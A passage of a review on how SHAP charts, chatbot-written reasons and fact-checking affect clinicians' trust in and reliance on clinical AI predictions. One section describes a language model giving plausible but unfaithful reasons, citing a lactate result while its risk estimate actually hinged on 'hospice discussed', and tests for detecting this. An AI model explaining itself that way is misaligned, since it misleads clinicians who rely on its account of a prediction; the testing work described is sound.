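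To find out whether the SHAP content matters, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction alone, with SHAP prose, or with equally fluent prose unrelated to the model. Some of the predictions should be wrong. A study of blood transfusion decisions, covered in the next section, compared different forms of explanation. Khalid and colleagues describe their survey as formative and call for larger studies.

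### When the predicting model gives its own reasons

A chatbot that estimates a patient's risk can write its reasons before or after the number. Reasons written first can influence the number, because they become part of the text from which the chatbot computes it. Reasons written afterwards can't, though they may still correctly describe which parts of the note did. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also distinguishes a model's step-by-step reasoning from an explanation produced after the fact. Neither is guaranteed to be faithful, because a language model learns to write text that is likely to follow, and a plausible medical reason is likely to follow a medical prediction regardless of what produced the prediction.

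Suppose a chatbot predicts a 30% risk of death and gives a high lactate result as the reason. The patient's note also contains the phrase "hospice discussed", which the chatbot doesn't mention. A researcher deletes each item separately and averages the prediction over ten runs, since a chatbot's answers vary.

| Version of the note | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Complete | 30% |
| Without the lactate result | 29% |
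| Without "hospice discussed" | 14% |

The stated reason hardly affected the prediction, and the phrase that did affect it is missing from the explanation. A doctor who checked the chart would find that the lactate result was high and would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Before concluding that lactate played no part, the researcher should look for other entries that carry the same information, such as "septic shock", and delete them along with the lactate result.

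When the chatbot writes its reasoning before the number, a researcher can run another test. The researcher leaves the note unchanged, changes "lactate is high" to "lactate is normal" in the reasoning, and lets the chatbot continue from there. If the prediction stays at 30%, it doesn't depend on that sentence. This test has a weakness too, because the chatbot may ignore the altered sentence if it contradicts the note.

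A model can also cite the text in front of it while answering from memory. Windisch designed a 2026 study to find out whether language models do this when they judge from an abstract whether a cancer trial succeeded. A model may have seen the trial during training and could then recall the answer from just the title or a trial identifier. The study therefore tests whether models follow an abstract whose reported outcome has been changed. This tests what the answer depends on and doesn't test the stated reasons directly, but it would reveal when a model's explanation wrongly attributes a remembered answer to the abstract. A hospital could run a similar test by changing a key finding in a note and checking that both the predicted risk and the stated reasons change to match.

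Clinicians' ratings can't replace these tests. The clinicians in Zhu and colleagues' study gave high ratings to the chatbots' reasons for predicting death, and they would probably have rated the lactate explanation above highly too.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, reports similar concerns from a skin-lesion study that included text explanations from a language model.

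### Checking the claims against guidelines

If nobody can be sure that a chatbot's reasons are faithful, clinicians can at least check whether they are true. Atomic fact-checking divides an answer into its smallest separate claims and compares each with a trusted source. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, built a system for cancer treatment that works as follows:

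1. GPT-4o answers a question using relevant passages from cancer guidelines.
2. It splits the answer into claims, typically about seven, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".
3. For each claim, the system finds the seven most similar guideline passages, and GPT-4o marks the claim true or false.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the false claims and checks them again, up to three times.
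5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected claims, and each claim links to a supporting passage.

*Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the idea by several of the same researchers. In the trial, 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings to AI treatment recommendations. Atomic fact-checking raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%, and average trust rose by nearly one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.94). More traditional ways of making the recommendations transparent had smaller effects (d = 0.25 to 0.50).

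Because the trial was randomised and had a baseline for comparison, it is much better evidence of an effect on trust than the survey of cardiologists.

Whether the extra trust is warranted depends on how many errors the checks catch. Vladika and colleagues had medically trained reviewers assess every claim. The system caught 47% of the false claims in a test set of 60 questions, and 46% in 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists plan a patient's treatment. It rarely marked a true claim as false. Checking improved half of the tumour board answers and made 7.5% worse.

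Nearly all approved claims can still be correct. If 30 of 1,000 claims are false and the checker catches 14, the remaining 16 are 1.6% of the claims it approves. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated checker had accepted and found five wrong, which gave an estimated error rate of 3.2% among all accepted claims. The errors were small but clinically relevant, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Claims that a second automated checker disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen ones, so clinicians could focus on the disputed claims.

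The links to sources also need checking. In Vladika and colleagues' tests, the best method for finding the supporting passage ranked the correct one first for only 75% of claims. Checks on facts about the patient are also weak, because guidelines don't contain those facts and the system compares them with the question the doctor typed instead. If the doctor pastes in a high lactate result from two years ago, a claim that the patient's lactate is high will pass the check.

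### A true claim is not an explanation of the model

Fact-checking compares a model's output with a guideline but does not examine how the model produced that output. Vladika and colleagues describe the checking as separate from the language model's internal reasoning. In the hospice example, "a high lactate level is associated with a higher risk of death" would pass any reasonable check, although the lactate result changed the prediction by only one percentage point. Conversely, a model might lower a patient's predicted risk because of a quirk in the hospital's paperwork. An explanation that reports this accurately is faithful, but no guideline will support it.

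How the model reached its answer may not matter much for a treatment recommendation. An oncologist mainly needs to know whether trastuzumab is right for the patient, and a guideline can largely settle that. But no guideline contains the correct risk for a particular patient. The checker can confirm that lactate, age and low blood pressure are risk factors, but it can't confirm that together they make the risk 30% rather than 12%. Every claim in an explanation could therefore be verified and sourced even though the predicted risk is badly wrong. A hospital needs calibration data from similar patients to judge the prediction, and someone has to change the inputs and run the model again to find out what produced it.

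## Whether SHAP explanations raise clinicians' trust

Clinicians who see a prediction both with and without a SHAP chart usually prefer to have the chart, but it doesn't necessarily make them trust the system more or follow its advice more closely. Researchers have measured preference, trust and reliance separately, and in some studies one rose while another stayed the same. Most of the systems studied were risk models that used laboratory results, vital signs or coded diagnoses, not language models, so the findings may not carry over to models that read notes.

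### How researchers measure trust

Studies usually have clinicians try a system and then fill in a questionnaire on how strongly they agree with statements about it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of a prediction tool with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, uses a trust scale with statements such as "I can trust the system". It also uses the System Usability Scale, which combines responses to ten statements on topics such as ease of use into a score from 0 to 100. A third common questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, covers whether an explanation is understandable, sufficiently detailed and useful.

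Answers to these questionnaires are often correlated. A doctor who likes how a screen looks may rate the system as easier to use, better explained and more trustworthy without learning anything about whether its predictions are right.

Interviews can show why clinicians gave a rating, but the clinicians are often predicting their own behaviour. A cardiologist might say that a chart would help her trust an alert before she has had to decide whether to act on one during a night shift.

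Weight of advice measures what clinicians do. Suppose a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood before an operation. The system advises 6, and the doctor settles on 5. The advice was 4 units away from the first judgement and the doctor moved 3 of them, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, give the formula as

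$$\mathrm{WOA}=\frac{|F-I|}{|A-I|}$$

where I is the initial judgement, A is the advice and F is the final judgement. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

The formula gives no result when the first judgement already equals the advice, so researchers have to drop those cases. It also doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. If the doctor reacted to the advice of 6 units by cutting the order from 2 to 1, the weight of advice would be 0.25, the same as for raising it to 3. When the first judgement is close to the advice, small changes have a large effect on the result. A doctor who starts at 5 units and orders in whole units can only ignore the advice or adopt it in full, unless she moves away from it or past it.

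Some researchers treat such behaviour as a form of trust. Panigutti's group calls weight of advice an implicit measure of trust, and *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counts physicians as trusting a language model's output when they rank it first for reliance. In this report's terms, both measure reliance.

Whichever measure of trust they use, researchers also need to know how clinicians would rate the same system without the explanation. The survey of cardiologists described earlier lacked that comparison.

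### Ten studies, one of them on SHAP

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Five reported increased trust, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation.

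The ten studies are too different to add up, though the count looks mildly encouraging. The number of clinicians ranged from 2 to 295, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in every study. The largest positive study surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who perceived the AI's results as more explainable were also more inclined to trust it. This is a correlation between two opinions, and a doctor who is enthusiastic about AI may well hold both. In another positive study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but the study relied on their own reports and did not measure the change.

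The three studies that found no effect also vary in strength. One had only two physicians and was mainly meant to develop a way to measure trust. A more informative one showed 223 doctors X-rays with or without marks indicating the evidence for the AI's advice. The marks made little or no difference to how much the doctors trusted the advice.

Seven of the ten studies were about medical images. Only one study, on antibiotic resistance in intensive care, used SHAP. Clinicians in that study said that charts and written explanations increased their trust, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. The review therefore provides almost no evidence about SHAP, though it is fair evidence that explanations have no uniform effect on trust.

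The two studies with mixed results come from one team working on cancer prescribing, and they offer some reasons for the variation. Some doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant to the case, or that delayed the decision, so those explanations couldn't change their trust. Others misunderstood an explanation, or read it only to confirm what they already thought.

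*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a later survey that covers more SHAP systems. In one study it covers, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a tool that recommended treatment for sepsis. SHAP explanations made the tool seem more useful to them, but their behaviour fell into four patterns, which the researchers called ignore, negotiate, consider and rely. The clinicians who found the tool most useful treated its recommendation as additional evidence alongside their own assessment. In another study, focus group participants liked the SHAP display for a children's intensive care model, but how much of it they could take in varied by role, and they generally preferred versions that took less effort.

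The survey also describes a study that asked clinicians how much they trusted a Bayesian network's predictions before and after they saw an explanation. The network predicted which injured patients would develop a clotting disorder. The clinicians generally trusted the predictions, and the explanation did not change their trust. They found the most detailed level of the explanation too complex. If the researchers had asked about trust only afterward, they would have recorded high trust and might have credited the explanation for it.

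### The blood transfusion experiment

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tests the question much more directly. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before surgery. They read short patient cases, made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. The advice came in three versions, each with six cases:

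- the result only
- the result with a SHAP explanation
- the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation in words.

Doctors saw the versions in different orders, so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one version. The table gives average scores for weight of advice and trust by seniority, and average usability scores across all 63 doctors. Faculty are the most senior, and residents are still training in their specialty.

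| Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust, faculty | 24.64 | 28.73 | 30.55 |
| Trust, fellows | 27.33 | 29.67 | 31.33 |
| Trust, residents | 25.70 | 28.77 | 31.02 |
| Usability, all doctors | 60.32 | 68.53 | 72.74 |

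Average trust was higher with SHAP than without it at every level of seniority. Residents' trust rose by about 3 points, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations of their scores, which is a sizeable effect for a chart. Adding the text raised trust by about 2 more points.

Faculty changed their orders the least when they saw only the result. If they had all first ordered 2 units and been advised to order 6, their average weight of advice implies an average final order of about 3.4 units with the result only, 4.3 with SHAP, and 4.9 with SHAP and text. Residents' average weight of advice rose less when SHAP was added (0.51 to 0.59) than when the text was added (0.59 to 0.73). With both SHAP and text, all three groups moved about three quarters of the way to the advice. The differences among the fellows were not statistically significant, but the published averages imply that only nine fellows took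 part.

The statistical test used is one reason to be careful about crediting SHAP with these gains. The published P-values for the groups come from the Friedman test, which ranks the three versions for each doctor and checks for any difference among them. A small P-value could therefore come mostly from the gap between the first version and the third. Accordingly, the study's main conclusion is that the third version increased acceptance of the advice compared with both the bare result and SHAP.

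The other reason is that each doctor saw all three versions. A bare result looks unfinished beside the other two, and doctors could easily guess which version the researchers hoped they'd prefer. Some of the usability answers fit this suspicion. On a scale of 1 to 5, agreement that the system's functions were "well integrated" rose from 2.81 with the result alone to 3.59 with SHAP and 3.83 with the text. Agreement that the system was unnecessarily complex barely changed (1.97, 1.97 and 1.94), so the extra material didn't put the doctors off.

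The study also doesn't show that doctors respond better to text than to SHAP, because the text appeared only alongside the SHAP explanation. The text may have helped doctors interpret the chart, or they may have read the text and ignored the chart. The third version also contained more information than the second, so its advantage may come from the clinical content rather than the use of sentences. A fourth version, with text and no SHAP, would have helped to separate these possibilities.

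The results by department are perhaps the most useful, although the groups are small.

| Department | Measure | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Trust | 24.50 | 29.29 | 31.36 |
| Emergency | Weight of advice | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical | Trust | 25.05 | 28.95 | 30.90 |
| Surgical | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Trust scores on the questionnaire rose by similar amounts in both departments. The emergency doctors' weight of advice nearly doubled, but the surgical doctors' increase was small and not statistically significant (P = 0.67). The questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference.

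### More reliance without more trust

Panigutti and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which reliance increased but stated trust did not. They asked 28 health workers, mostly nurses and only five doctors, to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future. Each participant did this for two similar patients, once with only the system's suggestion and once with an explanation as well. The predictions came from Doctor AI, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, which reads a patient's coded diagnoses in order. The explanation came from a different method in the same family as SHAP, which works by removing inputs. It coloured the past diagnoses that had mattered to the prediction and showed missing ones that would have changed it.

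The median weight of advice was 0 with the bare suggestion, so at least half the participants did not change their estimates. With the explanation, it was 0.31. The system always predicted a heart attack, which counted as advice of 100%, so at that weight a nurse who first estimated 40% would have ended at about 59%. Yet the participants' stated trust (P = 0.88) and their confidence in their estimates barely differed between the two versions.

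With 28 people, the study could have missed a modest change in trust, but participants' comments make the result believable. After seeing the suggestion alone, 54% of participants asked for an explanation, but most found it unsatisfying when they got one. A 24-year-old doctor had expected the explanation to make the decision easier but found that it made deciding "a lengthy and arduous process". Participants who thought better of the explanation also reported more trust (a correlation of 0.77). Many worried about being replaced by the system, with or without an explanation, and a better chart would do little to ease that worry. The explanation apparently led people to rely more on the suggestions even when they didn't much like it. The extra reliance did no harm in this experiment because every suggestion was correct.

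In other studies, explanations changed neither trust nor behaviour. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research on QCancer, a British regression model that estimates the risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. When general practitioners saw its predictions, their inclination to refer the patient changed 26% of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3% of the time. In a follow-up study, adding a chart of how much each factor contributed to the prediction did not improve the doctors' trust in the model or their use of it.

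Rago's group also cites a study of intensive care doctors' prescribing, in which a similar chart had no benefit over the prediction alone. Doctors' self-reported understanding of the explanation did not correlate with its effect on their prescribing. In a third study, on COVID-19 risk, users found the charts easy to interpret but showed no clear increase in trust in the predictions. These results make it unsafe to generalise from the transfusion experiment. The findings may differ partly because the decisions do. A doctor can adopt a recommendation about blood as it stands, but a general practitioner given a cancer risk of 4% must still decide what to do.

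### Reading a SHAP chart and understanding it

The most favourable results for SHAP come from a study of a sepsis test that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the tool's display for real patients with and without SHAP values. Each clinician completed eight assessments. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%), and in all 240 they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP.

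These results concern comprehension and preference. Watson and colleagues suggest that such transparency may lead more clinicians to adopt the tool, but their main outcomes did not include trust or reliance. A clinician's feeling of understanding an algorithm better is also hard to interpret, because a misleading chart could produce it as easily as an accurate one.

The experiment by Rago and colleagues suggests that people may understand these explanations less well than they seem to. It compared SHAP with occlusion, a version of leave-one-out that sets one factor at a time to the value of a healthy 40-year-old and records how much the predicted risk changes. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, not practising clinicians. They read invented cases with QCancer's estimate of the risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer. Everyone saw SHAP charts, which half compared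 with occlusion charts and half with occlusion explanations written as a list.

Most participants could find the most important factor, and 86% of the students did so in at least three of four cases. The researchers then asked participants to choose from four definitions of the percentage beside each factor. For SHAP, the right answer was that it represents the factor's importance across different combinations of the other factors. One tempting wrong answer was that it is the portion of the risk that belongs to the factor. The students had about a 24% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 25% from guessing. For occlusion, the figure was about 39%, though the difference could be due to chance.

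Finding the longest bar is therefore much easier than understanding what its length means. Misunderstanding the length could be harmless if a doctor only wants to know where to look in the patient's chart, but it matters if the doctor subtracts a factor's value to find the risk without it, the mistake described earlier.

Both groups rated occlusion about 0.4 points higher than SHAP for trust, on a scale from 0 to 10. Members of the public trusted the written list significantly more than the SHAP chart, but not the occlusion chart. Among the students it was the other way round. The researchers did not write out SHAP as a list because they saw no faithful way to put it in simple words, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the format. It also had no version without an explanation, and it asked how much participants trusted the explanation, not how much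 they trusted QCancer.

One of the example cases shows how little such ratings depend on whether the numbers add up. The patient, a 65-year-old smoker with difficulty swallowing, has a predicted risk of 31.9%. In the occlusion list, the swallowing problem raises her risk by 30.793 percentage points, her age by 28.743, and her indigestion by 22.111. With three further factors, the total is about 108 percentage points, more than three times the whole prediction. Each figure correctly describes how the risk would change if only that factor were different, but the figures can't all be shares of the same 31.9%. SHAP values for this patient would add up properly, yet participants tended to trust occlusion more.

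### What clinicians value and what they misread

Interviews help to explain why SHAP is popular. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany three explanations of a single prediction. The prediction came from a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to warn that a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. The explanations were a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals (altered sets of measurements that would change the prediction) and an "anchor" (a rule stating which measurements were enough to produce the prediction).

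Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked SHAP first. They liked the bars and colours, which they could read quickly, and 11 said the chart would help them judge when to trust the predictions. Ten said it agreed with their clinical reasoning. One cardiologist said of the top factor, a hormone that rises in heart failure, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance".

That comment is about plausibility, since the cardiologists couldn't check whether the model had used the hormone as the chart indicated. They saw explanations for only one patient, and two senior cardiologists had already reviewed these for clinical plausibility. The participants' approval therefore doesn't show how they would react to a chart with a strange factor at the top, when an explanation would be most informative.

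Seven of the 15 participants were initially unsure what the chart's values or units meant. "I don't know what a SHAP value is," one said. They were satisfied after a short explanation. Participants wanted the chart to also show the normal range for each measurement and whether it had been rising or falling. One said he could conclude little from a predicted risk of 83% alone, but would call the patient at once if the risk had increased tenfold.

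The counterfactual table caused more serious misreadings. Six participants thought its rows showed the same patient at successive times, but each row was a separate hypothetical case. Some saw the table as a guide to treatment, and others recognised the danger of using it that way. One row implied that a higher haemoglobin would lower the risk, and a cardiologist warned that somebody might order a transfusion in response, "which wouldn't be the right step". The cardiologist also pointed out that a sodium level in the table would be incompatible with life. SHAP charts can similarly lead readers to confuse what changes a prediction with what helps a patient, but they don't give target values.

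Preferences also depend on the kind of work clinicians do. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors to compare SHAP, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network as ways to explain predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed. The infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of cases, while the emergency doctors chose it in 44%. One emergency doctor, thinking aloud during the task, said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors already have.

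In the two recorded sessions, the doctors spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree. Speed is an advantage on a busy ward, but the doctors may also have given the charts less thought. Bergomi and colleagues raise this worry because the ten doctors agreed with most of the predictions even though half were wrong. All the doctors saw all three explanations before giving their opinion, so the study can't show what SHAP contributed to that agreement.

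A clear chart can also be useless if the reader can't judge the values it shows. If a model uses muscle and fat volumes from a scan, an imaging specialist may be able to tell whether the values make sense, but the oncologist who has to talk to the patient may recognise every muscle's name without knowing whether its volume is unusual. A language model that reads notes has an advantage here, because its inputs are words that clinicians wrote for each other.

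### When explanations conflict

Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, explored with 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units whether the disagreement between explanation methods described earlier might damage trust. Each participant looked at two patients for whom a warning system had correctly predicted deterioration. Two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind each alert. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm first, and the other did not list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

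The conflict did not bother most of the clinicians, as long as the alert was right. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, because finding out what was wrong with the patient was her job anyway. A senior doctor said different evidence often leads to the same conclusion in medicine. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said agreement with their own thinking builds trust, and three said ambiguous factors could confuse them.

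This tolerance is sensible if an alert only means "go and look at this patient", but it is less reassuring for other uses. The interviews dealt with alerts that were known to be correct, whereas clinicians at the bedside don't know whether an alert is correct. Explanations are partly meant to help clinicians judge a prediction that may be wrong, and two lists with different factors can't both be good guides to that. The tolerance also suggests that these clinicians used the lists to decide what to examine first, rather than as accounts of the model's reasoning.

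Rahman concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new. Junior staff may keep learning from them, while experienced staff come to depend on whether past alerts were right. Five of the German participants likewise said that trust takes a long time to build and comes from continued use. Nearly all the experiments on SHAP and trust last a single session, so they measure first impressions.

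### What else affects trust

When asked, clinicians rarely give explanations as their main reason for trusting a system. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41. Participants ranked clinical validation and freedom from algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons for trust, but they still consistently asked for explanations as a tool for their own use. They also trusted AI more with administrative tasks than with clinical decisions. In *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, another interview study, health professionals described accuracy and reliability as the main conditions of trust and said that errors or confusing output quickly destroyed it.

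*AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* allows a rare direct comparison of explainability and trust ratings. Sixty-eight clinicians each rated one of three fictional scenarios in which AI supported a clinical decision. They rated explainability lower in a triage scenario (3.92 out of 5) than in the other two (4.47 and 4.54), but trustworthiness did not differ significantly. This shows that a system can score higher on explainability without a visible gain in trust. However, the study could reliably detect only large effects, and the scenarios differed in more than their explanations, so it is weak evidence that explainability leaves trust unchanged.

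Learning more about explanations may not help either. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports on a panel of 29 people at a European university hospital, 11 of them health professionals and the rest mostly patients, students and other staff. They were still concerned about AI once they understood what explainability could and couldn't do. They also asked for much the same things as at the start, when their requests had included knowing where information came from and whether a human had reviewed the output. A SHAP chart couldn't meet any of those requests. The panel was small and self-selected, so its views may not be typical.

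People are not always good judges of what influences them. The nurses, for example, followed an explanation they disliked. A clinician may likewise say that validation matters most and still be swayed by a neat bar chart. Putting validation first is still reasonable for a hospital, because evidence that a model is well calibrated on its own patients is a better reason to trust the model than any explanation of a single prediction.

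### How far this applies to language models

*Stakeholder Perspectives on the Integration of AI in Diabetes Care*, a review of qualitative research, describes the study that comes closest to testing clinicians' trust in explanations of a language model's risk predictions. In this 2025 experiment by Samimi and colleagues, 30 health workers, 23 of them nurses, completed four tasks with a prototype that explains predicted risks related to blood glucose. The prototype combines a visual display with a conversational language model, and the study evaluated whether users trusted its explanations and could act on them. In such a hybrid, the language model may only conduct the conversation while another model computes the risk. Trust in the explanations could then come from the fluency of the conversation and have little to do with the prediction.

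The evidence on SHAP applies best to systems in which a language model fills in a form and an ordinary model calculates the risk from it. Clinicians would see a chart of named items such as tumour stage or impaired mobility, much like the charts in the studies above. They might trust it for the same reasons, and they might overlook the possibility that the language model filled in an item wrongly.

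The German cardiologists liked SHAP because they could take in seven bars at a glance. When a model reads the note directly, the display for a 500-token note has hundreds of coloured fragments, and praise for the bar chart does not show that clinicians would like this display too. Attention maps have even less support. The medical experts described earlier, who sorted research abstracts with highlighted text, found the predicted probability considerably more helpful than the highlights.

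In the randomised trial described earlier, atomic fact-checking, which links each claim to a guideline that clinicians can read, greatly increased trust. SHAP values have no such source to look up, so clinicians can check them only by running the model again.

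## Whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong

An explanation that makes clinicians follow a system more closely helps patients only if the system's advice is better than the clinicians' own judgement. Most studies of SHAP and trust can't show whether explanations help in this way, because they don't compare how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice. In the experiment on heart attack predictions, for example, every suggestion was correct. Other experiments have deliberately included wrong advice or checked clinicians' final answers against the truth, but nearly all of them involve diagnosis, often from images, rather than risk scores.

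### How more trust can lower accuracy

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 75% of cases correctly. With a computer system, she accepts some of its suggestions and uses her own judgement for the rest. The table shows her accuracy, assuming her judgement is equally good whether the system is right or wrong.

| Advice she accepts | System right 90% of the time | System right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
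| None | 75% | 75% |
| 40% of all advice | 81% | 69% |
| 80% of all advice | 87% | 63% |
| 80% of right advice, 20% of wrong advice | 91.5% | 81% |

If an explanation leads her to accept 80% of all advice instead of 40%, her accuracy rises by 6 percentage points with the better system and falls by 6 with the worse one. Her answers on a trust questionnaire could be identical in both cases. In the last row, she can partly tell right advice from wrong, and her accuracy improves even with the system that is right only 60% of the time.

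Average accuracy is hard to interpret when a system is more accurate than the people using it, because anything that makes them follow its advice more often will raise their average, even an explanation that contains no information. Researchers need to report results for right and wrong advice separately to show whether people became better at telling them apart. Accepting wrong advice because it comes from a machine is called automation bias.

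### Early results with biased models and skin images

One argument for explanations is that they let clinicians catch a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with image-based explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, 226 hospital clinicians saw predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

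The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. Systematically biased models seriously lowered accuracy. The explanations did not help clinicians recover from this decline, even though they showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

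The explanations therefore showed evidence against the biased predictions, but to use it, clinicians had to notice that the highlighted area was irrelevant and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. Explanations of text could work better, because an irrelevant word in a note may be easier to recognise than an irrelevant part of an image. But some faults look medically sensible in text too, as the hospital-records artefact in Delphi-2M did.

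In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built explanations from features that dermatologists use. Their system checks for signs such as black dots at the edge of a mole, predicts melanoma if it finds at least two signs, and outlines them on the image. The 116 clinicians judged images first without the system, then with its predictions, and finally with both its predictions and explanations.

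The explanations raised the average trust rating only from about 6.7 to 7.0 out of 10, an increase of between 3% and 4%. The published increase of 17.5% appears to be an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which gives rises more weight than falls. For example, a change from 2 to 4 counts as +100%, but a change from 4 to 2 counts as −50%.

Trust also did not rise with the system's confidence. In the final phase, clinicians could see this confidence, but their trust averaged 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. Trust varied much more with agreement, averaging 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the system's diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed, so the ratings partly reflected whether the system confirmed what they already thought.

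The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the system's wrong predictions before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards. This increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped clinicians reject wrong predictions.

### What explanations add to a prediction

Two other imaging studies had a similar sequence. In one, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and the explanations were heat maps. In the other, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head.

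| Participants and task | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians, melanoma or harmless mole | 66.2% accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% accuracy | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 10 clinicians, age of fetus | 23.5 days' average error | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Most of the improvement came from the predictions. The further gains from explanations were small, and none was statistically significant. Explanations always came last, so practice could account for some of these gains.

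The ultrasound study is the closest of the three to risk prediction, because the clinicians estimated a number and could move part of the way towards the model's estimate. The explanations showed parts of earlier scans that the model considered similar to the new one. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate in two situations:

- The model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, and the clinician moved towards it.
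- The model's estimate was no closer to the truth, and the clinician did not move towards it.

By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.3). The measure is based on the decision to move toward the model's estimate, not the accuracy of the final estimate. Suppose the true age is 140 days, a sonographer first estimates 150 and the model estimates 125. If she then settles on 140, she is exactly right, but her decision counts as over-reliance because the model's estimate was less accurate than her first one.

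Trust ratings were slightly lower with explanations, but the difference was not significant. Two clinicians' average errors fell by 7.1 days when they saw explanations, while two others' rose by more than 4 days. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but no characteristic recorded beforehand, including experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. One of the two whose errors rose most said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". With only ten participants, some of the variation between clinicians may be chance.

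More detail can also make decisions worse. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast images with increasingly detailed AI advice. Their accuracy was about 74% when they saw only the suggested diagnosis, and 7 percentage points lower when they also saw probabilities and the tumour's estimated location. Trust did not change significantly. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline in accuracy.

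### When a chatbot's advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that measured how much harm wrong text advice can do. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

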